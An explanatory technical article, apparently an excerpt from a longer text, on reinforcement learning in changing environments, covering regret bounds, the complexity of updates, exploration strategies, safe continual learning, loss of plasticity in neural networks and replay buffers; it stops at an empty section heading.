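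For an environment with N abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING has a regret of about √(S × A × H³ × N × T), where T now counts episodes, and that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case except by constant or logarithmic factors. For ten changes in a million trips, the regret is about 16 seconds a trip, compared with 68 for RestartQ-UCB. The improvement comes from assuming that the environment stays the same between changes, which lets the agent learn each version properly. In their experiments, DARLING also beat the other methods on drifting environments, though the proof doesn't cover those.

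DARLING doesn't need to be given the number of changes in advance, but its proof assumes that the changes come far enough apart to detect and that the agent can reach the places where they happen. A builder who doesn't know the rate of change still has to judge whether those conditions are likely to hold.

### How much computing one small change can require

An agent that knows exactly what has changed must still work out how the change affects its values. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked how much computation this takes. They considered the smallest possible change to an MDP's transitions, in which some probability moves from one next state to another for one action in one state. The agent only has to keep a rough estimate of the starting state's value.

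The theorem assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about a problem in logic. If SETH is true, the time per change is almost proportional to S × A × H in the worst case, and no algorithm can keep the average down to, say, (S × A × H)^0.99. With a million states (S), 10 actions (A) and 100 steps (H), each small change can take something like a billion operations, so the agent might as well start again.

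The proof shows that fast updates would make it possible to solve the maximum inner product problem faster than is possible if SETH is true. Given two collections of n sets each, B₁ to Bₙ and C₁ to Cₙ, the problem is to find the B and the C with the most elements in common. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams, 2017) showed that if SETH is true, no algorithm can find even an approximate answer much faster than by comparing all n² pairs.

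To turn this into an MDP, suppose the courier can hand a parcel to any of n depots, and each depot sends it to one of its streets at random. The courier receives a reward of 1 if the street is on today's list. Suppose depot 1 serves streets 1, 2 and 3, depot 2 serves streets 3, 4 and 5, and the list is streets 1 and 2. Depot 1 then has a value of 2/3 and depot 2 a value of 0. If the list changes to streets 4 and 5, the values swap.

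The depots stand for the B sets and the lists for the C sets, so the value of the best choice gives the largest overlap between today's list and any depot. Putting each of the n lists into the MDP in turn solves the problem. There are far fewer streets than depots, so switching to a new list takes only a few small changes to the MDP. If handling each change took much less than n operations, the total would be much less than n², which SETH rules out.

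However, if each depot serves a hundred times as many streets as the list contains, even a perfect match earns a reward only 1% of the time, and a rough estimate of the value would miss it. Papadimitriou and Peng solve this by letting the agent try again, up to 100 times in this example. The chance of success is then at least 63% if some depot serves every street on the list, and below 2% if every overlap is at least 50 times smaller than the list. A rough estimate is easily enough to tell these cases apart.

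Updating estimates takes much less computation when an action is added than when an existing one changes. If actions are only ever added, the time per change depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required, but hardly at all on the number of states. Because a new action can never lower a value, the algorithm can ignore small increases until they add up to a significant change.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that agents may do well to explore a little after each change and start from scratch when that stops helping. This is reasonable, but the theorem describes the worst case. When the courier's bridge closes, only a few values change, and methods such as prioritised sweeping can find them quickly. The theorem also applies only to values stored in a table, although Papadimitriou and Peng expect a similar result for values computed by a neural network.

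### What remains of the theorem

SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. In k-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each with at most k variables, and every clause must hold. SETH states that as k grows, no method can be much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently released algorithms that refute it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n) for every fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes both SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis.

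Papadimitriou and Peng's reasoning is still valid, but it now starts from a false assumption, so it doesn't prove anything about how much computation updates require. Their conclusion may still be true, as Lance Fortnow stresses about the consequences of failed hypotheses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

The maximum inner product problem has another basis, the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two collections each containing n lists of zeros and ones, whether some list from the first and some list from the second never have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that this takes close to n² time, even when the lists' length is only a constant times log n.

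SETH implies this conjecture. The proof splits a formula's variables into two halves. For each assignment to either half, it writes a list with one position per clause, putting 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when no position has a 1 in both lists. Each half has 2^(n/2) assignments, so a fast way to find such a pair would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability. The converse doesn't follow, because a fast algorithm for k-SAT can exploit the structure of the formula, which arbitrary lists needn't have.

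Chen (2018), in *On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product*, proved that the orthogonal vectors conjecture alone implies that maximum inner product is hard to approximate within any constant factor. Papadimitriou and Peng's proof needs this hardness only for a factor of about 50, so it should work with the conjecture in place of SETH. They don't make this substitution, but nothing else in their argument seems to depend on SETH.

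The conjecture is still open, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), and the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to give a faster method for orthogonal vectors. But the conjecture has lost much of its support, because SETH was the main reason to believe it. The hyperclique hypothesis, which is about finding fully connected groups in a generalised kind of network, supported a version of the conjecture for longer lists until *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted that hypothesis too. Fischer credits the result almost entirely to AI.

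Two newer results support the conjecture, but only for longer lists. Chukhin proved it outright for circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are much weaker than ordinary computers. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives hardness from a new assumption about satisfiability, which researchers have had little time to try to refute. Neither result is enough for Chen's proof, which starts from short lists, because the problem could be hard for long lists and easy for short ones.

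The theorem on updates is therefore best treated as a conjecture with a good argument behind it. A fast general method for updating values would probably also yield a much faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors, which researchers have failed to find despite decades of effort. Since the refutations of autumn 2026, their failure is weaker evidence that no such algorithm exists.

Without any such assumption, researchers can prove only a much weaker bound. Ko (2026), in *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness*, studied programs that keep track of which points in a network can reach which others as new links are added. Either adding a link or checking whether one point can reach another must sometimes take on the order of (log n / log log n)² memory accesses, where n is the number of points. The result should carry over to MDPs, because links can be represented as actions,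 and if there is a reward at the destination, a state's value shows whether the destination can be reached from it. For a million states, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 21 memory accesses, whereas Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem would require close to a million operations.

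## Exploring to find what is unknown or has changed

An agent corrects its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. When route A slowed down, the courier with a step size of 0.1 switched to route B after seven slow trips, leaving its estimate for A at 30.4 minutes. If A then speeds up to 20 minutes again, the courier can't learn this by taking B. It keeps choosing B, which takes 30 minutes, because its estimate for A is still 30.4, and so it loses 10 minutes every morning.

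A single trip by A would lower the estimate to 30.4 + 0.1 × (20 − 30.4) = 29.4 minutes, which is enough for the courier to go back to A.

### Exploring at random

The simplest way to ensure the courier sometimes tries A is the ε-greedy rule. The agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the best estimate. If ε is 0.1 and there are two routes, half of the random choices are A, so the courier tries A on 5% of trips. On average, the courier takes 20 trips to find out that A has improved, and loses about three hours in the meantime.

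A larger ε shortens the wait but wastes more trips when nothing has changed. Random trips by the slower route add an average of 5ε minutes per trip, and the wait after each reopening of A adds about 20/ε minutes. If A reopens once every N trips, the total is 5ε + 20/(εN) minutes per trip, which is smallest when ε = 2/√N. The best ε is therefore 0.1 if A reopens once in 400 trips, and 0.02 if it reopens once in 10,000.

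This assumes that one try is always enough, but every random trip on A while it is slow pushes its estimate closer to 40 minutes. Starting from 40, the courier needs seven fast trips on A to bring the estimate below 30. The courier tries A about once in 20 trips, so this takes about 140 trips.

Random exploration is useful even in a fixed environment. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Sutton and Barto, reports a test of agents on 2,000 problems with ten actions each. An agent that never explored found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, a few unlucky results led it to stop trying that action. An agent that chose at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1) usually found the best action sooner, but could never take it more than 91% of the time. Builders sometimes reduce ε over time to avoid this waste. That makes sense if the environment stays fixed, but it leaves the agent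 little chance of noticing later changes, whereas a constant ε keeps it exploring at the same rate.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses a simple example to show that exploration also has to be combined with forgetting. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 for roughly the first half of the run and 1 after that. An agent that keeps plain averages won't prefer the second action until it has seen at least as many ones as zeros. It explores at the same rate before and after the change, so there is at least an even chance that it still won't prefer the second action by the end. Exploring more doesn't help, because it adds zeros before the change as well as ones after it. For every exploration rate ε, the agent can lose at least T/8 in reward over T steps.

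### Optimism and confidence bounds

An agent can also explore without any randomness if its initial estimates are far too optimistic. Suppose the courier first assumes that both routes take no time at all, and always takes the one with the lower estimate. Each trip takes longer than estimated, which raises the estimate for that route, so the courier keeps switching. If A always takes 20 minutes, B always takes 30, and the step size is 0.1, the courier takes B on 11 of its first 47 trips. B's estimate is then 20.6 minutes, and A's never quite reaches 20, so the courier never takes B again.

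On the ten-action problems, this method eventually did better than ε-greedy. But Sutton and Barto call its drive to explore "inherently temporary", so it is poorly suited to a changing environment. If B later drops to 10 minutes, the courier won't find out. Algorithms such as RestartQ-UCB address this by restoring the optimistic values at every restart.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods give each action a bonus for uncertainty. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

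Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average reward from action a, N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken it, t is the number of steps so far, and c controls how much the agent explores. The bonus shrinks when the agent takes the action and grows slowly when it doesn't.

The logarithm has no upper limit, so the agent never gives up on any action, but its tries of the worse ones become very rare. Suppose c is 10 minutes and the courier knows that A is 10 minutes faster. If we ignore A's own small bonus, the courier tries B whenever N(B) is below ln t. The courier therefore tries B about seven times in the first 1,000 trips, and only seven more times by the millionth.

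UCB does so well in a fixed world because it rarely tries options that seem worse, but the same behavior can hurt it when the world changes. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that any method whose losses grow only as the logarithm of T in a fixed world can lose on the order of T/log T in a changing one. If an agent tries an option fourteen times in a million trips, those tries are about 70,000 trips apart on average, and an improvement in that option can go unnoticed until the next try.

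They analysed two remedies, sliding-window UCB and discounted UCB. Sliding-window UCB computes both the average and N(a) from only the last τ steps, while discounted UCB gives older steps less weight. With a sliding window, if the courier rarely takes B, its old trips by B drop out of the window, N(B) falls, and the bonus rises again. With a window of 1,000 trips, the courier tries B about seven times in every 1,000 trips for as long as it works, which adds an average of about four seconds per trip.

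Mendelson and Tadmor proved that the worst-case loss of sliding-window UCB over T steps grows at least roughly as T^(2/3), whatever the window length, even if the environment changes at most once. The worst-case loss of EXP3.S, an algorithm that picks actions at random with changing weights, grows only roughly as √T. This difference matters more in theory than in practice, because with the published constants, the bounds guarantee that EXP3.S has the smaller worst-case loss only beyond about a trillion steps.

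### Thompson sampling and information that expires

In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent keeps a probability distribution for each action's average reward. At each step it draws one value from each distribution, takes the action with the highest value, and uses the reward it receives to update that action's distribution.

If trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, then after four trips by each route the courier knows each average only to within about 5 minutes, and B gets the better draw on 8% of mornings. After 25 trips by each, B gets it about once in 5,000 mornings. Exploration therefore fades. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) recommends limiting or discounting old observations when the environment changes over time. The courier's uncertainty about a neglected route then grows again, which makes the courier more likely to try it.

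This remedy can make the agent explore things that aren't worth knowing. Suppose a third route, C, takes either 10 or 60 minutes, decided by a fair coin flip each morning. Its average of 35 minutes is much worse than A's 20. But a courier who uses Thompson sampling to guess this morning's times draws 10 minutes for C half the time, and so takes C on half of mornings, even though C's time on one morning doesn't help predict its time on the next.

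Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, identified this flaw. Their method, predictive sampling, gives low priority to information that will soon stop being useful, and it beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) develops the same idea and trains a network by supervised learning to approximate the resulting policy. Both methods rely on prior knowledge of how the environment tends to change, which the agent's designer may not have.

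### A path that closes and a path that opens

An agent choosing between two routes can test the alternative with one unusual choice, but in a maze it may have to make several in a row. In the mazes that Sutton and Barto altered, Dyna-Q eventually found a way around a blocked path but never found a new shortcut in the 3,000 steps after it opened. If an agent's model overestimates the reward from a route, the agent soon discovers the error by taking that route, but if the model underestimates the reward, the agent avoids the route that would reveal the error.

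Dyna-Q uses the ε-greedy rule, but the rule made little difference in the shortcut maze. Suppose an agent makes one move in ten at random, in any of four directions, and needs to make five particular moves in a row, none of which is best according to its model. The probability of each move is 2.5%, so the probability of all five is about one in 100 million.

Dyna-Q+, the variant that found the shortcut, makes such excursions on purpose. It also earned more than Dyna-Q in the maze with the blocked path, both before and after the change. For every action in every state, it records the number of steps, τ, since it last tried that action there. When it practises, it treats the reward for the action as

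r + κ√τ,

where r is the reward its model predicts and κ is a small constant. The agent receives this bonus only in imagination. But because the bonus enters the updates, it spreads backwards through the values like any other reward, and the agent can plan a long trip to collect several bonuses. If κ is 0.01, five moves that the agent hasn't tried for 400 steps carry a bonus of 0.2 each. Before discounting, they add up to 1, which is as much as the agent earns at the goal. An agent that used the bonus only to choose its next move, a variant that Sutton and Barto set as an exercise, would test the moves next to its usual path but couldn't plan a trip across the maze.

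Dyna-Q+ also plans with actions it has never tried in a given state. In its initial model, these actions leave the state unchanged and give no reward, so the bonus is the only reason to try them.

The bonus also makes the agent test an option less often the worse that option seems. Suppose κ is 1 minute and the courier believes that A takes 40 minutes and B takes 30. After 100 trips without trying A, its bonus reaches the 10-minute difference, so the courier tests A about once in 100 trips. If the courier believed that A took 50 minutes, the bonus would have to reach 20 minutes, which takes 400 trips. Unlike the bonus in ordinary UCB, this one doesn't shrink as experience builds up, because it depends only on the time since the last try.

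All this testing can reduce the reward an agent collects. In the shortcut maze, Dyna-Q+'s lead narrowed slightly before the shortcut opened, presumably because the agent was still checking paths that hadn't changed. In a large environment, an agent that keeps rechecking everything may have little time for anything else.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent that sees the world through a camera can't keep a τ for every state, because it almost never sees the same image twice. Curiosity methods instead reward the agent for finding things its model can't yet predict. The total reward at each step is

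rₜ = rₜᵉ + βrₜⁱ,

where rₜᵉ comes from the environment, rₜⁱ is the curiosity reward, and β sets its weight. This helps most when the environment's own rewards are sparse.

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using the model's prediction error as the curiosity reward. The error falls as the agent learns about a place, so the agent moves on. But if what it sees there is random, the error never falls. The standard example is a television showing static, which a curious agent can keep watching forever.

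In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the effect in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents started on the edge of the random half and explored for 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how badly each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns.

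| Curiosity reward | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Error above the expected minimum | 1.86 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learnt essentially nothing about the fixed half. It spent almost all its time with the static. The last row shows Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in which a second network, the critic, learns how much error will remain in each place after training. The agent is rewarded only for error above that level. The critic estimated the noise accurately after only 400 steps, because learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. Random moves did well partly because the grid had no walls.

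Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a similar idea on harder tasks in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the agent when its model predicts better than the previous version was expected to. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that gives its first points only after a long series of correct moves, their agent began to score within 20 million steps, while Random Network Distillation, a well-known curiosity method, needed 50 million.

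They also removed the usual rewards from a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and put three rewards in random places. Without noise, their agent covered 76.5% of the possible positions and speeds, which was less than four of the six other agents covered. When they added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, it still covered 67.0%, the most of the seven. Another agent's coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. So this method is a good choice where there is noise, but others explore more widely where there is none. Some other designs can also handle noise. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent that learns how states relate over time covered an entire grid of 256 by 256 cells that included a noisy region.

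None of these experiments changed the world after the agent had learnt it. An agent with this kind of curiosity would probably miss a reopened bridge for the same reason as a Dyna-Q agent. Once the agent can predict a place, the curiosity reward there falls to zero, and it can't rise again until the agent goes back and is surprised. A bonus for elapsed time, as in Dyna-Q+, gives the agent a reason to go back.

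### Exploring where mistakes do harm

So far, a wasted try has delayed the courier by a few minutes. If one of an agent's ten actions wrecked the vehicle instead, an agent with ε at 0.1 would take that action once in 100 steps on average, even after it had learnt the result. The Dyna-Q+ bonus would only delay the next wreck. With κ at 1, the bonus outweighs a penalty of 1,000 after the action has gone untried for more than a million steps.

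The usual approach is to record harm as a cost, separate from reward, and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit. A builder can also add a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones before the agent carries them out. But *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a shield responds only when the agent proposes an unsafe action, and doesn't predict that changing conditions will make safe adaptation difficult.

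Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured how well existing methods stay safe while they adapt. In one test, a simulated running robot lost a leg or got it back every million steps and had to stay below a speed limit. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that ignores costs, earned an average reward of 2,079 with a total cost of 7,368. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update to keep costs within a set limit, earned about a quarter less reward (1,536), but its cost was about a fifteenth of PPO's (496). CPO also forgot more. When a condition came back, it had lost 59% of what it had gained there, compared with 24% for PPO.

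The conflict was sharper in a test with a robot arm, which had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. The task changed every two million steps. The test measured how well the arm avoided tipping the mug by adding up the mug's tilt angle over training.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 89% | 112,000 |
| CPO | 85% | 69,000 |
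| PPO-Lag (adjusts a penalty for cost) | 12% | 56,000 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,000 |
| CPPO-PID (adjusts the penalty faster) | 1% | 18,000 |

Coursey and colleagues' own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On the running robot, it had the lowest cost of any method and a reward slightly above CPO's. With the arm, no method combined a high success rate with a low cost, and the safest ones probably had low costs largely because they did very little. Costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the methods' exact ranking by cost is uncertain, but the gap between 85% and 14% success is too large to dismiss.

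The timing of the accidents matters most for a changing world. CPO's costs jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the mug and the rule about it hadn't changed. They jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but rarely finished the task. An agent that has learnt to respect a limit may therefore break it while adapting to something else. The test was lenient, because Coursey and colleagues told the agents when the task changed and allowed occasional violations.

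One response is to make the agent more careful before a change arrives. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a system that forecasts how conditions will develop. It compares how fast the agent would have to adapt to stay safe with how fast it can adapt, and restricts the agent's behaviour if the agent may be too slow. In simulated motorway merging, LILAC+ had fewer safety violations than agents with fixed limits or no limits, and still earned competitive rewards. The method depends on good forecasts, so it can make a courier slow down before forecast ice but can't prepare the courier for a bridge that collapses without warning.

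## Keeping a neural network able to learn

Exploration gives the agent new evidence, but the agent must still be able to learn from it. An agent that keeps its values in a table can always do this, because each update changes only one entry. A neural network stores everything it has learnt in one shared set of weights, which leads to two separate problems, forgetting and loss of plasticity.

Suppose the courier estimates every trip as the distance times a single weight, w. In the northern district, w settles at 2 minutes per kilometre. The courier then moves to the slower southern district, where w rises to 5, and every estimate for the north becomes two and a half times the correct value. The courier has forgotten the north but could go back and relearn it as easily as the first time.

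Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn. A large network that has been through hundreds of changes in its environment may adapt to the next one more slowly than a new network would, or never adapt properly.

### An ant on a changing floor

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that agents cycling through a series of Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies. The best-known demonstration of this loss is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to move forward quickly without wasting effort. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to relearn how to walk. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

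PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, did well until the first change in friction and then got worse and worse. Special settings for Adam, the rule that sets the size of each weight's update, helped a good deal but didn't stop the decline. Adding L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, largely stopped it. So did adding the team's own method, continual backpropagation, combined with a little L2.

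In another experiment, PPO trained the ant for 50 million steps with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. An agent's data changes as its policy changes, and here that seems to have been enough to ruin the network even though the friction stayed the same.

An agent may stop improving only because it is collecting poor data, so Dohare and colleagues also tested networks on labelled images, where the learner can't affect what it sees. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, and all the tasks were equally hard. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about as well as a network with no hidden layers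 does.

### What goes wrong inside the network

Only the learner's weights change over time, so something about the small random weights of a new network must make it good at learning. Dohare and colleagues found three properties that fade with training.

Having all its units active helps a network keep learning. The usual kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and is called dead. A small change to its incoming weights then doesn't affect the network's error, so training doesn't change those weights and the unit stays dead. Over the course of 800 tasks with scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units died.

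The weights also grow. Large weights tend to make the error far more sensitive to some weights than to others, so an update small enough to be safe for the sensitive weights barely changes the rest.

Finally, the features collapse into a few dimensions, so many units carry the same information. The effective rank measures this collapse, using a table of the units' outputs for a sample of inputs. The table's singular values give the strength of each independent pattern in it, and dividing them by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ). Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the layer is redundant.

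These measures don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse even though it barely changed any of the three measures.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth mechanism, for agents that store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. Suppose an agent has fitted its estimates to k − 1 episodes as well as it can, so those episodes no longer push the weights. One more episode makes up only 1/k of the data, so its push, or gradient, is only 1/k as strong as it would be alone. For the thousandth episode, that is a thousandth of the strength. This result applies most directly to the last step of an episode. Earlier steps learn from estimates that are themselves changing, which adds a second push that needn't shrink at the same rate.

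### Replacing units one at a time

Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight affects the error and adjusts it accordingly. Continual backpropagation adds a few operations after every such update, in each hidden layer:

1. Update each unit's utility, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
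2. Count the units older than a set age, such as 1,000 updates. Multiply this count by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, take the unit with the lowest utility among them. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract 1 from the total.

With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the layer replaces an average of about 0.005 units per update, or one unit roughly every 200 updates. A new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does, because its outgoing weights are zero. Its utility is also zero, so without the age limit the method would soon replace it again.

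Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods need a random component to maintain plasticity. Their own results are less clear-cut, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness yet kept a network improving over 5,000 image tasks and did well on the ant with changing friction. It did less well when friction stayed constant, where the weights became too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

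A remedy that works in one setting may fail in another, so it needs testing before it is reused. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) examined algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from fresh data. Several remedies developed for other settings failed, and some did worse than doing nothing. The remedies that worked consistently belong to a class they call regenerative, which broadly means that they keep drawing the weights back towards the state of a new network.

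### Gradual change

Most of these experiments change the task abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tests how much that matters. Liu and Mou trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, repeatedly replacing the labels with new random ones. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Steps of 50% helped only partly.

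They explain this by picturing the error as a landscape in which training moves the network to the bottom of a valley. A small change in the task shifts the valley slightly, and the network can follow it. An abrupt change can leave the network stuck in a worse valley. Their proof makes the strong assumption that each small change only slightly stretches or turns the landscape. Halfway through the blending, every image has the same label, an even mix of all ten digits, and learning this label may partially reset the network. But in their language tasks, gradually swapping old examples for new ones also preserved plasticity, and that method has no such midpoint.

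Even slow change can make a network worse at learning. In one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, only one input bit flipped at a time, and the error still rose with all six kinds of unit they tried. This is weaker evidence than the ant on the constant floor, because the network had only five hidden units and the result may not carry over to large networks.

When an agent's environment keeps changing, forgetting may be a bigger problem than losing the ability to learn. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* reports tests in which the body mass of four simulated robots changed every ten episodes. Methods that protect old knowledge performed better than both continual backpropagation and resetting the network's last layer. The more effective protective method, synaptic consolidation, gives each weight a chain of hidden copies, each slower to change than the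 one before. Neighbouring copies pull each other's values closer together, so new experience can change the working weight quickly while the slower copies draw it back toward its earlier value.

The main test favoured memory because the masses kept returning to earlier values, but consolidation also helped when the drift didn't repeat. The researchers measured only performance, so the agents may also have been losing plasticity.

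### Noise

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity directly. They add a random offset to each of the network's current outputs, train the network to match these new targets for a fixed number of updates, and calculate the fraction of the error removed. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

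One experiment used SAC, an actor-critic method, to train agents for a million steps on three simulated bodies, with five runs per setting and varying amounts of noise in the observations or actions. On a running four-legged robot, observation noise made agents lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, more quickly, and most runs that learnt nothing had lost nearly all of it. The pattern was weaker on a walking humanoid. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise left the agents more plastic on average, perhaps because it stopped them from settling early on a simple behaviour. The more plastic agents scored slightly lower on this task, so high measured plasticity does not guarantee good performance.

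Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps was the best remedy under observation noise, and its advantage grew with the noise. Unlike restarting a table, this keeps the stored experience, so the agent can relearn from it. Most of the loss of learning ability happened early in training, which suggests resetting often at first and less often later, though nobody in this study tried that schedule. The worst failures involved runaway value estimates. On the four-legged robot under heavy noise, these estimates grew enormously and training never recovered.

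### Stored experience that is out of date

SAC and many other methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample at random for each update. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After the environment's rules change, the buffer still holds records made under the old rules. If the courier's buffer is full of 20-minute trips by route A when the bridge closes and the trip starts to take 50 minutes, an estimate fitted to the whole buffer lags behind the change, as a plain average does.

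The simplest correction is to draw recent records more often. Wu and colleagues give each record a weight of 1 − age/T, with a small minimum, so a record half as old as T is half as likely to be drawn as a new one. This restored the size of the gradients and improved scores by 13.7% to 30.1%, with the largest gain when the agent made five updates per step instead of one. Favouring old records shrank the gradients and lowered scores. The tests used standard simulated robots and Atari games whose rules stay fixed, so the gains come from keeping up with the agent's own changing policy. Favouring recent records should help even more when the environment also changes.

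Age is a crude way to choose records when only some of the roads have changed, since old records of the other roads are still correct. A popular alternative, prioritised replay, picks records with large temporal-difference errors, on the theory that the agent can learn the most from them. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, point out that this favours outdated records after a change. Once the courier has learnt that A takes 50 minutes, the old 20-minute trips have the largest errors, so the method replays them most often.

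DEER trains a small classifier to tell the latest rewards from slightly earlier ones. If the classifier can tell them apart, the environment has probably changed. DEER then estimates D, the amount by which the change altered the value of each stored action, and gives records from before the change a priority of 2/(1 + exp(|D|)). A record the change didn't affect gets 1, and one with D = 3 gets about 0.1. Among records from after the change, DEER favours those with a large D while the agent is adapting and those with large errors later.

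In one test with a simulated running robot, friction and joint damping changed greatly halfway through training. Over the next 100,000 steps, DEER averaged a reward of 9,856, compared with 8,044 for the best rival and 5,204 for prioritised replay. With no change, all the methods scored about the same. The results are averages of five runs, and the test used a single abrupt change, which is the easiest kind to detect.

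### Whether reinforcement learning makes language models forget less

Two studies from autumn 2025 compared how much language models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested their other skills. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with no noticeable loss elsewhere. Models given supervised fine-tuning with large updates learnt the task but lost some of their other skills, while those given small updates lost less but never reached the same score on the task.

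In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same in a language model with 3 billion weights and a robot-control model with 7 billion. They trained dozens of versions by each method so they could compare those that did equally well on the new task.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less than training on labelled examples does. Suppose a model gives answer X 50% of the time, Y 10% and Z 40%, and both X and Y are correct. Rewarding correct answers makes X and Y more common in roughly their existing proportions, ending near 83% and 17%. A set of labelled examples might contain only Y, so the model would have to switch to an answer it rarely gave. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, is 0.51 from the new distribution to the old in the first case and 2.30 in the second.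 The reverse divergence, from old to new, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models.

Both groups attribute the benefit to training on the model's own current outputs. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by having the model generate new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's behaviour, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

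So reinforcement learning does not generally protect against forgetting, and PPO did forget in Coursey and colleagues' test with a running robot. Staying close to old behaviour is also a handicap if the environment now requires something the model almost never does. Each model in the two studies learnt only one new task, which is too few to show whether a language model keeps its plasticity.

### What to monitor

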